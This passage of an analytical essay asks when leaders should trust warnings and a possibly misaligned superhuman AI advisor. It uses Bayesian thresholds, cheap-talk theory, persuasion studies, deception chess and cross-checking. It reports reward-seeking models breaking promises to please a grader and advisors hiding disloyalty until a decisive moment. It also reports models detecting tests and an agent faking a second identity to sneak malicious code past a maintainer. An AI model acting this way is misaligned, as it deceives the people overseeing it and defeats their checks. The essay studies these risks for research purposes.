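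President Zelensky thought Putin was bluffing. Ukrainian commanders expected any main attack to come in the Donbas, where they had been fighting since 2014, and saw the troops north of Kyiv as a diversion, so the Russians north of Kyiv at first outnumbered the defenders by 12 to 1. Zelensky also had reason to play down the danger in public. In January he asked Biden to tone down the messaging because talk of invasion was causing panic in the markets, at an estimated cost of more than $15 billion, and he feared people would flee the country. His commander-in-chief wanted to mobilise faster but could not for political reasons.

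The Americans correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine, but they badly misjudged how the invasion would go. A senior Ukrainian official recalls being told that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days, and American officials reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. He stayed, and Russia failed to take Kyiv. A leader who trusted the Americans completely might have prepared better for the invasion but also fled when it came.

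### Why leaders discount warnings

In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter attributed the surprise to the difficulty of separating signals from noise. American officials had many signs that Japan might attack, but these were mixed with far more information that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing. The signs were easy to pick out only after the attack. Her explanation fits the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, for which Stalin's agents gave him several different dates, better than the Hamas attack of 2023, for which Israel had the enemy's own plan.

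Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people can misread even clear signals by fitting them to what they already believe. Zeira saw an exercise where others saw preparations for war. Jervis did not regard this habit as mere stupidity, because nobody can interpret ambiguous evidence without some prior belief. But people can easily dismiss reports one at a time that would be convincing together. Suppose an attack is 1% likely and each of ten independent reports is twice as likely to arrive if an attack is coming as if it is not. One report raises the chance only to 2%, while all ten raise it to 91%. An officer who explains away each report before the next arrives will still put the chance at 1% after all ten.

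Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compared surprise attacks that succeeded with attacks that authorities prevented. Dahl found that prevention required precise, tactical warning and policymakers who were receptive to it. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the French and German governments had much of the detail but were not very receptive. This explanation can be circular, because we often judge whether leaders were receptive by whether they listened. A warner who gives a precise date will also look unreliable if the enemy waits another week.

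*Warning about War* (2020), by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, treats warning as an attempt to persuade. A warning's success depends not only on whether it is true but also on who gives it, how they give it, and what the recipient already believes and wants. V had the evidence but held a low rank in a service that, according to Hanauer and Connell, stifled dissent, especially from women. The Americans had rank and evidence, but they had been wrong about Iraq.

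In a 1978 article, Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable, that decision-makers cause the worst of them more often than analysts do, and that most reforms create new problems. For example, making a warning system more sensitive produces more false alarms, and people soon learn to ignore an official whose job is to disagree. After 1973, Israel's military intelligence set up a unit to challenge accepted views, but in September 2023 "red teams" re-examined assumptions about Hamas and largely agreed with them.

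### How much an alarm should change a leader's mind

A calculation shows how serious the problem of false alarms is. Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 1%. A warning service raises the alarm in 90% of the months when an attack is coming and in 5% of the months when none is. In 10,000 months, one would expect:

| | Attack coming | No attack coming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
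| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, so the chance of attack after an alarm is about 15%. The service is good, but attacks are so rare that most of its alarms are false.

A 15% chance may still be enough to justify acting. If acting costs C and would prevent a loss of L in the event of an attack, it pays on average when

chance of attack > C / L

The threshold depends on the response, as these invented figures show.

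| Response | Cost | Loss prevented if attack comes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep soldiers at their posts over a holiday | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Call up the reserves | 10 | 80 | 12.5% |
| Strike first | 60 | 100 | 60% |

At 15%, cancelling leave is the best of the three responses, and calling up the reserves is still better than doing nothing. At 90%, calling up the reserves is the best. A leader who asks only whether the warning is true may overlook a small precaution that would be worthwhile even if the warning is probably false.

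A leader weighing a warning also has to count any danger that responding would create. Suppose a surprise attack would do Stalin 100 units of harm and an attack on a prepared army would do 60. At a 15% chance of attack, preparing prevents 6 units of harm on average (0.15 × 40). But suppose preparing could also provoke a war that Hitler had not planned, which would do 60 units of harm. Preparing would then do more harm than good if the chance of provoking him exceeded about 12%. If the chance that Hitler was already planning to attack were 90%, preparing would be worthwhile even if it were certain to provoke a war.

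If a better warning service raised false alarms in only 0.1% of quiet months, an alarm would mean about a 90% chance of attack. But the leader would have to know that the rate was this low. By the rule of three, establishing this from the service's record alone would take about 3,000 quiet months, or 250 years, without a false alarm.

Suppose the leader thinks the service's false-alarm rate is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. After an alarm, the probability of attack is then only about 26%, much closer to the 15% implied by the higher rate than to the 90% implied by the lower one. This is because the alarm is itself evidence that the service has the higher rate. So even if the service is nearly perfect, the leader may be right, given what the leader knows, to treat its first alarm as probably false.

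### The alarms that leaders were right to ignore

Historians have good reason to study the warnings that came before disasters, but studying those warnings makes leaders look more foolish than they were. With the 5% false-alarm rate, a leader who ignored every alarm would be right 495 times and wrong 90 times, and only the 90 mistakes would become famous. So the fact that warnings preceded most surprise attacks does not show that leaders ignore warnings too often.

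One famous alarm that was correctly ignored came from a machine. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide and reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Like Zeira ten years earlier, Petrov trusted his prior belief over the evidence in front of him, but Petrov's belief was correct.

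This objection is strongest when the response is expensive or dangerous, as a nuclear launch would have been. It is a weaker excuse for leaving aircraft parked in rows in June 1941 or the Gaza border thinly guarded in 2023. Even if most such warnings were false, dispersing the aircraft and adding guards would have been worth the effort.

### What a superhuman warner would change

A superhuman adviser could read every report and weigh them together. It would have noticed that the plan Israel obtained in 2022 was a fuller version of the one from 2018, and could have told the chief of staff directly, so that he did not have to rely on a sergeant's emails passing through several layers of officers. It could also recommend the cheapest adequate response, which might matter more than raising the leader's confidence that an attack is coming from 15% to 30%.

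Even a perfect reader of the evidence could not predict a decision that the enemy had not yet made. Grabo pointed out that once troops are in position, the order to attack may come only a few hours beforehand, and American analysts correctly expected Putin to decide at the last minute. An enemy can also make real preparations and then stop, as Egypt did repeatedly in 1973, so even a perfect reader would raise some false alarms.

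An adviser's record of warnings might look worse than it deserves, because an enemy may call off an attack after seeing that the defender is ready. Suppose that 90 of an adviser's 100 warnings are real, the leader mobilises every time, and half of the real attackers then give up. The leader will see 45 attacks after 100 warnings and may conclude that the adviser is wrong more often than right. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt meant to attack in May 1973, so the most famous false alarm of that year may have been partly true.

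Better intelligence would not have removed the drawbacks of acting. Meir rejected a first strike even after she had accepted that war was coming that day. A perfect forecast would have given Zelensky a much stronger reason to mobilise, but announcing it would still have frightened investors and sent people to the border. More facts about Russian troops might not have persuaded the French, who already had a clear picture of the build-up. They disagreed with the Americans about Putin's intentions, which satellite images could not show. A leader who suspected the warner of planting falsehoods would be even harder to persuade.

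The prime minister deciding about the two brigades is in a stranger position than any of these leaders, because the generals are warning of an invasion while the advisor recommends the kind of restraint that proved disastrous for Stalin's army in June 1941. A prime minister who knows that history will find the advice harder to accept than one who is thinking of the mobilisations of 1914.

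## Rational distrust of an advisor that may be misaligned

A misaligned advisor is one whose aims differ from those of the person it advises, whether or not this shows. So far the prime minister has mostly doubted whether the advisor is right about the neighbour. But the advisor might know that withdrawing the brigades will bring an invasion, and recommend withdrawal for that reason. If the prime minister can't rule this out, it may be reasonable to refuse the advice even though the advisor has better judgement than any human, since that judgement would make a misaligned advisor more dangerous.

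### The threshold for following advice

Let G be what the leader gains by following the advice if the advisor is aligned, and L what the leader loses by following it if the advisor is misaligned, both compared with the leader's own choice. If m is the probability that the advisor is misaligned, following the advice gains on average

(1 − m) × G − m × L

This is positive only if

m < G / (G + L)

| Possible loss compared with possible gain | Follow only if m is below |
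|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 80% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times as large | 17% |
| 20 times as large | 4.8% |
| 100 times as large | 1% |

Perhaps withdrawing would spare the country a border war if the advice is sound, but would lose the country its independence if the advice is treacherous, and the prime minister considers independence twenty times as important. If m is 10%, following the advice has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the prime minister should refuse. Refusing will waste good advice nine times out of ten, and would look stubborn to someone who saw only those cases, but it is still the correct policy.

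By the same formula, it can be rational to obey an advisor that is probably hostile. Miller and colleagues imagine a player who must pick one of N doors, only one of which hides a prize. An oracle knows which door it is, but the player doesn't. A guess wins 1 time in N, so the player should follow the oracle if the chance that it is friendly is greater than 1/N. With ten doors, the player should follow even an oracle that is 85% likely to be hostile, because the 15% chance that it is friendly is better than the 10% chance of guessing right. The player has little to lose, and neither does a government that is about to lose a war anyway.

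A misaligned advisor doesn't have to work against its leader on every question. One that wanted only to keep its computers running might have good reason to prevent an invasion. The m in the formula should therefore count only the cases in which the advisor and the leader want different outcomes from this decision.

The estimate of m, the probability that the advisor is misaligned, should also take account of the advice itself. Suppose the prime minister put m at only 2% before the crisis. An aligned advisor might recommend stripping the frontier of armour in 5% of such crises, because doing so is seldom wise, and a misaligned one in 50%, because it is a good way to do harm. The recommendation then raises m from 2% to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.049), or about 17%. That is well above the 4.8% limit, so the prime minister may be right to refuse the advice even if it was right to trust the advisor before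 the crisis. Counterintuitive and dangerous recommendations raise m the most, and in the erosion argument much of the advisor's edge comes from recommendations like these.

### How likely misalignment is

Nobody can measure m for a superhuman advisor, but researchers have looked for misaligned aims in existing models. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to aim for high scores from the grader instead of aiming to do what its developers intended. These aims are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader scores highly what the developers want.

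Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from two stages of a training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to its supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

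| Share of promises broken | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% |
| Later version | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. The training run included no safety training, so these percentages don't describe any product on sale, and a model can seek approval without aiming to harm its users. But seeking approval is enough to make opaque advice untrustworthy, because the advisor would give sound advice where people can tell good from bad and advice that merely looks good where they can't. It could have an excellent record on hospital waiting lists and still be unreliable about the brigades.

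Some experts think the danger is large and close. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field (2026), *'Sock puppets'*) and put the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military (Wells (2026), *Driverless*).

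The chance of a takeover is not the same as m, because a misaligned advisor might never get an opportunity to take over, and a takeover might come from some other system. Many researchers would also give a much lower figure than Christiano's. But a leader who used 10% as a rough guide to m should refuse any advice whose possible loss is more than nine times its possible gain.

### What a good record shows about aims

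The rule of three, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate when no failures have been observed, assumes that failures are accidental. A misaligned advisor can choose when to fail, so the value of its record depends on whether it behaves differently while people are checking.

Let m start at 20%. If a misaligned advisor would slip on 10% of checkable questions, it would get through 30 of them without a slip only 0.9^30, or about 4%, of the time. An aligned advisor would always get through, for simplicity. After 30 clean answers,

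m = (0.2 × 0.042) / (0.2 × 0.042 + 0.8) ≈ 1%

If a misaligned advisor would instead answer every checkable question correctly and wait until the decisive one to mislead the leader, its record would match an aligned advisor's and m would stay at 20%. A leader seldom knows whether a misaligned advisor would be careless or patient, so the last column below assumes that the two are equally likely.

| Clean answers | m if it would be careless | m if it would be patient | m if either is equally likely |
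|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 8% | 20% | 14% |
| 30 | 1% | 20% | 12% |
| 100 | Under 0.001% | 20% | 11% |

If the possible loss is twenty times the gain, 16 clean answers are enough to justify following an advisor that would have been careless if misaligned. In the last column, no number of clean answers is enough, because m can never fall below 11%. The prime minister's three hundred recommendations would rule out a careless traitor but would not rule out a patient one.

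Leaders could try to disguise tests as decisive questions. But Christiano warned in a lecture that AI systems can notice when they are being tested, and said they already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Højmark and colleagues also found that some models recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the answer they thought would pass.

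A misaligned advisor also takes a risk by waiting, because the decisive question may never come, or the government may replace the advisor with a newer model first. Changing advisors often would make waiting less attractive, but the government would have to start a new track record for each one.

Correct forecasts don't solve this problem either. If the advisor correctly predicts that the neighbour will cancel a grain contract, the prime minister has good reason to think it understands the neighbour. But a misaligned advisor with the same understanding would have made the same prediction, so the forecast is evidence of the advisor's ability, not of its aims.

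### Why talk cannot settle the question

The prime minister could ask the advisor whether it is loyal, but a disloyal one would also say yes. Economists call communication cheap talk when sending a message has no direct consequences for the sender and the recipient can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found that differing aims limit how much cheap talk can convey, even if both sides are perfectly rational and the recipient knows exactly how their aims differ.

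Suppose the advisor knows the right number of battalions to keep on the frontier, while the leader knows only that it lies between 0 and 100, with every number equally likely. The advisor wants ten more than the right number. If the leader took the advisor's figures at face value, the advisor would add ten to the right number. If the leader subtracted ten to correct for this, the advisor would add twenty, and so on, so the leader can't believe any exact figure the advisor gives.

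A rough message can still be honest. The advisor can say whether the right number of battalions is above or below 30, and the leader can then choose the midpoint of that range, 65 or 15. When the right number is exactly 30, the advisor wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It prefers 15 when the right number is lower and 65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie. The leader's typical error falls from 29 battalions to 18, though honest exact figures would have reduced it to zero. If the advisor wanted at least 25 extra battalions, the leader couldn't believe even this rough message and would learn nothing.

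The extreme case is advice from a known enemy. If the leader tends to follow the advice, the enemy will recommend whatever does the most harm. If the leader tends to do the opposite, the enemy will recommend the right course so that the leader rejects it. The only stable outcome is that the recommendation carries no information and the leader ignores it.

An advisor that is only suspected of being an enemy can still be useful, but suspicion reduces what a loyal one can achieve. Miller and colleagues point out that a hostile oracle can say anything a friendly one can. An advisor whose only goal is to please creates a milder version of the problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) shows that even people who see through the flattery learn less, because the advice depends less on the facts.

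A claim is more convincing when the speaker would lose a lot by lying, as with Anthropic and OpenAI's warning about encryption, but a superhuman advisor usually has no money or position to stake on its advice.

### Suspicion in the laboratory

People's distrust of advisors does not always follow theory. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, tested this with 262 participants, mostly students at Waseda University in Tokyo. Each guesser tried to work out whether a hidden pot was blue or red. A blue pot held three blue balls and two red ones, and a red pot held the reverse. In each of 10 or 20 rounds, an advisor drew three balls, putting each one back, and recommended a colour. The pot stayed the same throughout, so an honest advisor's knowledge improved over time.

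Some advisors earned money when the guesser was right, some whenever the guesser chose blue, and some whenever the guesser chose red. The guessers knew how likely an advisor was to be honest, but not which kind they had. In theory, a guesser with no other information should always follow the recommendation, even if the advisor is probably biased. Biases towards blue and red are equally common, so they cancel out, and the chance that the advisor is honest makes the recommendation slightly better than a coin toss.

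When human advisors might be biased, guessers followed their recommendations only about 75% of the time. They were less likely to follow a recommendation that had just changed or one that the advisor had repeated for many rounds. A change suggests that the evidence is weak, and repetition can suggest bias. When guessers knew that the advisor was honest, repetition no longer made them less likely to follow the advice, but changes still did.

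Guessers correctly took frequent changes as a sign of honesty, since a biased advisor has no reason to change its recommendation. But they still followed the advice less when it changed. An advisor that recommends withdrawal every day for a week may therefore seem biased, while one that changes its recommendation on the sixth day may seem never to have known what to recommend.

In some groups, a computer program replaced the human advisor. Guessers followed it about 6 percentage points more often than they followed people, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was clearer, at 15 points, when the advisor was in fact biased. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that algorithmic advice could reduce distrust because people don't suspect a program of hidden motives. But these guessers knew the program's exact rules, including its 10% error rate. Nobody can give a prime minister the rules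 that a superhuman advisor follows, and that advisor may have hidden motives.

Guessers who could draw one ball of their own each round had some evidence, though weak, to check the advice against. They followed fewer wrong recommendations, and their guesses were no less accurate overall.

### Chess with liars

The chess experiment that Miller and colleagues proposed is closer to the prime minister's problem. In it, hostile oracles would be common enough that always ignoring the advice would beat always obeying it. Four AI systems would be trained together: the player, a friendly oracle, a hostile oracle and an opponent that has no information about the oracles. Researchers could then measure how likely an oracle must be to be friendly before the player starts to use its advice. A threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. The player might also do best by following only advice it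 can understand.

A hostile oracle would find it hard to make the player lose. Obviously bad moves would expose it, so it would need moves that look good but fail later. If it first gave strong advice to gain the player's trust, the player might reach a position good enough to win without more help. The paper is a proposal and reports no games.

In 2023 members of the online forum LessWrong tried a version with human advisors. A weak player faced a stronger computer opponent, with help from three advisors who were better than both. One advisor was honest and the other two were trying to make the player lose. The player knew that some advisors were lying but not which ones, and none of the advisors could use a computer.

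| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, rated about 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
| Advisors' ratings | About 1500–1600 | About 1900 |
| Opponent's rating | Estimated at 1200–1300 | Officially 1400, probably inflated |
| Time limit | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Result | Win | Loss |
| Player's view of the liars | Thought one of them was probably the honest advisor | Identified one, then the other after learning there were two |

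On those ratings, Alex would normally have scored about 9% against the computer, so the win suggests that the advice helped. *Deception Chess*, the organiser's account of the first game, says that Alex judged the moves instead of trying to identify the liars, and avoided anything that looked risky. This worked, though Alex ended the game 70% sure that Aphyer, one of the liars, was the honest advisor.

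Aphyer had planned to build trust by being almost entirely honest and then betray Alex later, as a patient misaligned advisor would. But the computer played so badly that the game was effectively over before he did. Aphyer did invent a danger to Alex's queen to steer him away from what all three advisors thought was the best move. A chess engine later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had saved Alex from a blunder. A superhuman liar would be unlikely to help its target by accident like this. The honest advisor recommended a sacrifice that would have led to a simple win, but the others found it too suspicious to play.

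Max lost the second game by capturing a rook and giving up his queen. The honest advisor had called the capture a horrible blunder, but a lying advisor urged it and time was running out. Max said afterwards that he was sure the one who urged it had been lying. Knowing who the liar was did not help him, because he lacked the time and skill to judge the move itself.

Commenters disagreed about what the second game showed. Max had also misread chess notation, and one commenter thought a beginner who did this would lose even with three honest advisors. Another replied that confusion and haste are part of the real problem, since people who ask AI systems for help with a subject they barely understand will also make basic errors. Others wanted many short games instead of a few long ones, or an opponent that sets traps, so that a liar could mislead the player just by not mentioning them. One argued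 that once the gap in skill is large enough, the player can judge advice only by general principles, which liars can appeal to as easily as honest advisors can.

Two games between amateurs prove little. The result was worse in the game with the wider skill gap between advisors and player, but the player in that game was also less experienced, so either could explain it. A superhuman advisor would also be much further above a prime minister than these advisors were above Max.

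### Persuasion and the feeling of being convinced

The prime minister might read the forty pages, question the advisor for an evening and be convinced. That conviction is evidence for the advice only if good advice is more likely to produce it than bad advice is. If an advisor could convince people of anything, their conviction would not be evidence that its advice was good.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured something similar in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants earned money for correct answers on a two-option quiz. A persuader, either a person paid for successful persuasion or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Participants knew that the advice might not be helpful.

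| Persuader | Chose the suggested answer when it was right | Chose it when it was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid person | 85% | 35% | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% | 1.9 |

If right and wrong suggestions are equally common, someone who ends up agreeing with a human persuader is 71% likely to have the right answer, compared with 66% for someone who ends up agreeing with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was better than humans at arguing for the truth, but its advantage was larger when it argued for falsehoods, so agreeing with it was weaker evidence that an answer was right. Its influence faded over repeated questions, which gives some hope for leaders who learn how their decisions turned out. However, the Claude model tested is far behind current models.

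When people have no ready answer to a question, true arguments may persuade them no more than false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had an AI argue for or against it. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Participants rated the misleading AI higher for the strength of its arguments and for telling them something new. However, large changes in belief were more common toward the truth than away from it.

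When the researchers instructed the AI to use only accurate information, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. A leader could give an advisor the same instruction, but it would make the advisor safer only if the advisor obeyed it.

Current AI systems also beat expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 19,000 conversations, most about British policy. The AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. In a separate test, an AI raised more than three times as much extra money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

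The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the other side had made things up. The prime minister might therefore be better off asking for two pages than forty.

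Training for persuasion can make the problem worse. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that further training and better prompts greatly increased persuasiveness. The more persuasive models tended to give less accurate information, according to the University of Oxford (2025).

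Sceptics doubt that these results carry over to ordinary life. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence that AI has persuaded people on this scale outside experiments. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thinks that AI is still less persuasive overall than a typical professional, partly because the experiments are so contrived. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg's team surveyed people again five to ten months later.

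These objections are weaker for a leader who consults an advisor. Much of the difficulty of persuading people in ordinary life is getting their attention, but the prime minister has already agreed to read the advice and ask questions, much like a participant in these experiments. Nor does it protect the prime minister that the effect fades over months, because the decision is due in thirty-six hours.

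### Other AIs as a check

If neither the record nor the argument can settle the matter, the prime minister could try the cross-check among independently built AIs that Hill and Blair propose, and have people investigate whenever the AIs disagree.

Suppose three advisors, each 20% likely to be misaligned, all recommend withdrawal. For simplicity, assume that aligned advisors always agree, that misaligned ones do too, and that a mixed group splits. If their aims are independent, the chance that all three are misaligned is 0.2³ = 0.8%, and the chance that all three are aligned is 0.8³ = 51.2%. Their agreement therefore reduces m from 20% to 0.8/(0.8 + 51.2), or about 1.5%. The real figure would probably be lower, since misaligned advisors with unrelated aims would seldom recommend the same harmful action.

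But half of that 20% might come from a flaw in training methods that all three developers use, which would misalign all three advisors together. Their agreement then reduces m only to about 14%. Because the possible loss is twenty times the gain, the prime minister should follow the three advisors in the first case and refuse in the second.

There is some reason to expect different advisors to share aims. Højmark and colleagues argue that pleasing the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many kinds of training, and they cite signs of it in models from different developers. Three advisors that had each learned to recommend what looks good would agree because the advice looked good, whether or not it was.

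An advisor might also fake agreement from others. Christiano described a safety test in which a Claude agent tried to get malicious code past a software project's maintainer by creating a second identity that posed as an ordinary user and supported its request (Field). Cross-checking works only if the advisors can't communicate with or impersonate one another.

Even an honest panel would lose some good advice. If one advisor is much better than the rest, the others may not recognize its best ideas, as most Go players would have missed AlphaGo's move 37. Requiring agreement limits the government to advice that the panel's weakest member can recognize as good. Sending disagreements to human staff doesn't help much if the staff can't tell which advisor is right.

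Debate is meant to help people judge such disagreements. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one, so that the judge could reach a right answer they couldn't have found alone. Miller and colleagues suggest letting their friendly and hostile chess oracles debate this way.

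The conspiracy experiments are somewhat encouraging. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory and a second conversation had rebutted its false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But the researchers told participants that the first AI had misled them, whereas a judge in a real debate doesn't know which side is lying. Max heard the honest advisor's warning and still lost his queen. Debate also fails if the two systems share an aim that conflicts with the judge's, because neither has a reason to expose the other.

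### Asking only for advice that can be checked

A safer policy is to use the advisor only where people can check its answers. If a check catches a share d of harmful advice and never rejects good advice, the expected loss from a misaligned advisor falls to (1 − d) × L, and the limit becomes

m < G / (G + (1 − d) × L)

If bad advice would lose twenty times what good advice would gain, a check that catches 95% of harmful advice raises the highest acceptable probability that the advisor is misaligned from 4.8% to 50%. A government could then benefit from an advisor that it thought was almost as likely as not to be an enemy. Cryptographers could use attacks proposed by AI agents, regardless of the agents' goals, because they could check the attacks.

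The check has to cover the recommendation itself as well as the facts offered in support of it. A misaligned advisor could support a disastrous plan with true, checkable facts and leave out the one that mattered. Checking a mathematical proof is reliable partly because a proof that omits a necessary step fails the check, whereas an argument for withdrawing an army can omit a decisive fact even if every claim in it is true.

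A leader who follows this policy also loses the benefit of any advice that people can't check. If the staff in the earlier example of ten recommendations could check only the eight unsurprising ones, the leader would keep at most 17% of the advisor's edge, about half the 32% that the distrustful leader kept.

Researchers in Christiano's own field may need advice from AI systems that could be misaligned. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligent AI, and that the hope is for AI systems to work out a solution themselves (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). Researchers would then have to decide whether to trust advice on how to make AI trustworthy from systems whose aims they could not yet verify.

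## Partial adoption of plans whose parts depend on each other

A leader who follows only the advice that the staff can check will often carry out part of a plan and drop the rest. The steps of a plan usually depend on each other, so dropping one can lose more than that step would have gained. The formula for the realised edge leaves out this extra loss because it assumes that every recommendation stands alone. Suppose withdrawing the brigades is one of five steps, along with the television broadcast, a private message to the neighbour's army chief, a grain contract, and anti-tank guns hidden behind the nearest river. The broadcast gives moderate officers on the other side a reason to argue for standing down. If the prime minister moves the brigades but refuses to make the broadcast, the frontier is open and the moderates lack that reason, which leaves the country less safe than if the prime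 minister had ignored the whole plan.

### The theory of the second best

Economists worked out a general version of this problem in the 1950s. An ideal economy has to meet many conditions at once, such as every price equaling the cost of producing one more unit. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that when one condition cannot be met, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable" (quoted in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, 2008). The best course still available, called the second best, may differ from the ideal in every part. Until then, most economists had apparently thought it sensible to meet whichever conditions they could.

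*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) quotes Lancaster's own example from a later memoir. The economy in the example has three sectors: a competitive one, a monopoly that nobody can change, and a monopoly that the government regulates. The government should generally set the regulated price above the cost of production, although the ideal rule is to set it equal to that cost.

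For example, suppose gas and electric heating each cost 10 to supply, and a household would pay 3 more for electric. The household should therefore have electric heating, but the electricity monopoly charges 15. If the government prices gas at its cost of 10, the household chooses gas, saving 5 and giving up comfort worth 3. Society loses that comfort and saves nothing, because both kinds of heating cost the same to supply. At a gas price of 13, the household would choose electricity. But a higher gas price also makes some people heat their homes too little, so the best price balances the two effects.

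The proof concerns any problem in which someone maximises a value that depends on several quantities, subject to a limit on which combinations are possible. At the optimum, the rate at which one quantity can replace another without loss of value equals the rate at which the limit allows people to trade one for the other. If one of these rates is stuck at the wrong level, the best levels for the other rates usually change too. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, points out that the mathematics is not specific to economics, so it could apply to a war plan as well as a tax system.

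The theorem shows only that copying the remaining parts of the ideal is not, in general, the best choice. Adopting part of a plan can be better or worse than adopting none of it, depending on how the parts interact.

### Complementarity and the steel mills

Two practices are complementary if adopting one increases the gain from adopting the other. In symbols, where V is the value of each combination,

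V(both) − V(first only) > V(second only) − V(neither)

In *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) used this idea to explain why manufacturers were changing so many things at once as they moved from mass production to flexible factories making many products. Machines that can switch quickly between products are of little benefit to a factory that still makes one product for months at a time.

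*The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, 1997) compared 36 very similar steel production lines owned by 17 companies. Some used a traditional system of narrow jobs, strict work rules, hourly pay and close supervision. Others had adopted some or all of a set of newer practices, including teams, incentive pay, flexible job assignments, employment security and training. Lines with the whole set were substantially more productive than traditional ones. The working-paper version (Ichniowski et al., 1995) reported that adopting individual practices in isolation had no effect on productivity.

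Nobody assigned the practices at random, and companies that adopted the whole set may have been better run in other ways. But the lines did the same job, and the researchers visited the plants and tracked productivity over time, which removes many of the usual objections. The result is also milder than the open frontier example, because mills that adopted a single practice became neither more nor less productive.

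Managers at such a mill who introduced teams, kept hourly pay and saw no improvement would have reason to conclude, wrongly, that teams don't work. A government that tests one step of its advisor's plan before committing to the rest may be misled in the same way, and the failure will count against the advisor's record.

Not every mill adopted the whole set, even though it worked so well. Ichniowski and Shaw (1995) argued that the lines were similar enough to expect similar gains, so the reluctance must have come mainly from the difficulty of changing, which included learning about the practices and overcoming resistance from managers and workers with long experience of the old ones. The youngest plants were considerably more likely to have the new practices. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Encouraging Teamwork Can Boost Manufacturing Productivity*, Shaw says that some established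 companies changed only after they had "bottomed out" or a new owner had bought the mill. Likewise, a new government, or one that has just suffered a disaster, might be the most likely to adopt a superhuman advisor's plan in full.

Complementarity is harder to establish outside such a uniform industry. Porter and Siggelkow (2012) point out in *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* that some interactions depend on context, so two practices may support each other in one firm but not in another. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of the evidence, recommends studying many elements of an organisation together, because studying only a few may not show how the system works.

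### A five-step plan

Suppose a plan gains 10 points if the government completes all five steps and loses 4 if it starts but leaves any step out. If the government carries out each step with probability p, independently of the others, the plan is worth

10 × p⁵ − 4 × (1 − p⁵)

At 80% adherence, the government completes the plan 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and the plan is worth about 0.6 points on average. Below about 78% adherence, the plan is worse than doing nothing. By contrast, five independent steps gain 0.8 points each, whatever happens to the others.

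| Adherence per step | Chance of completing all five | Linked plan | Independent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10.0 | 4.0 |
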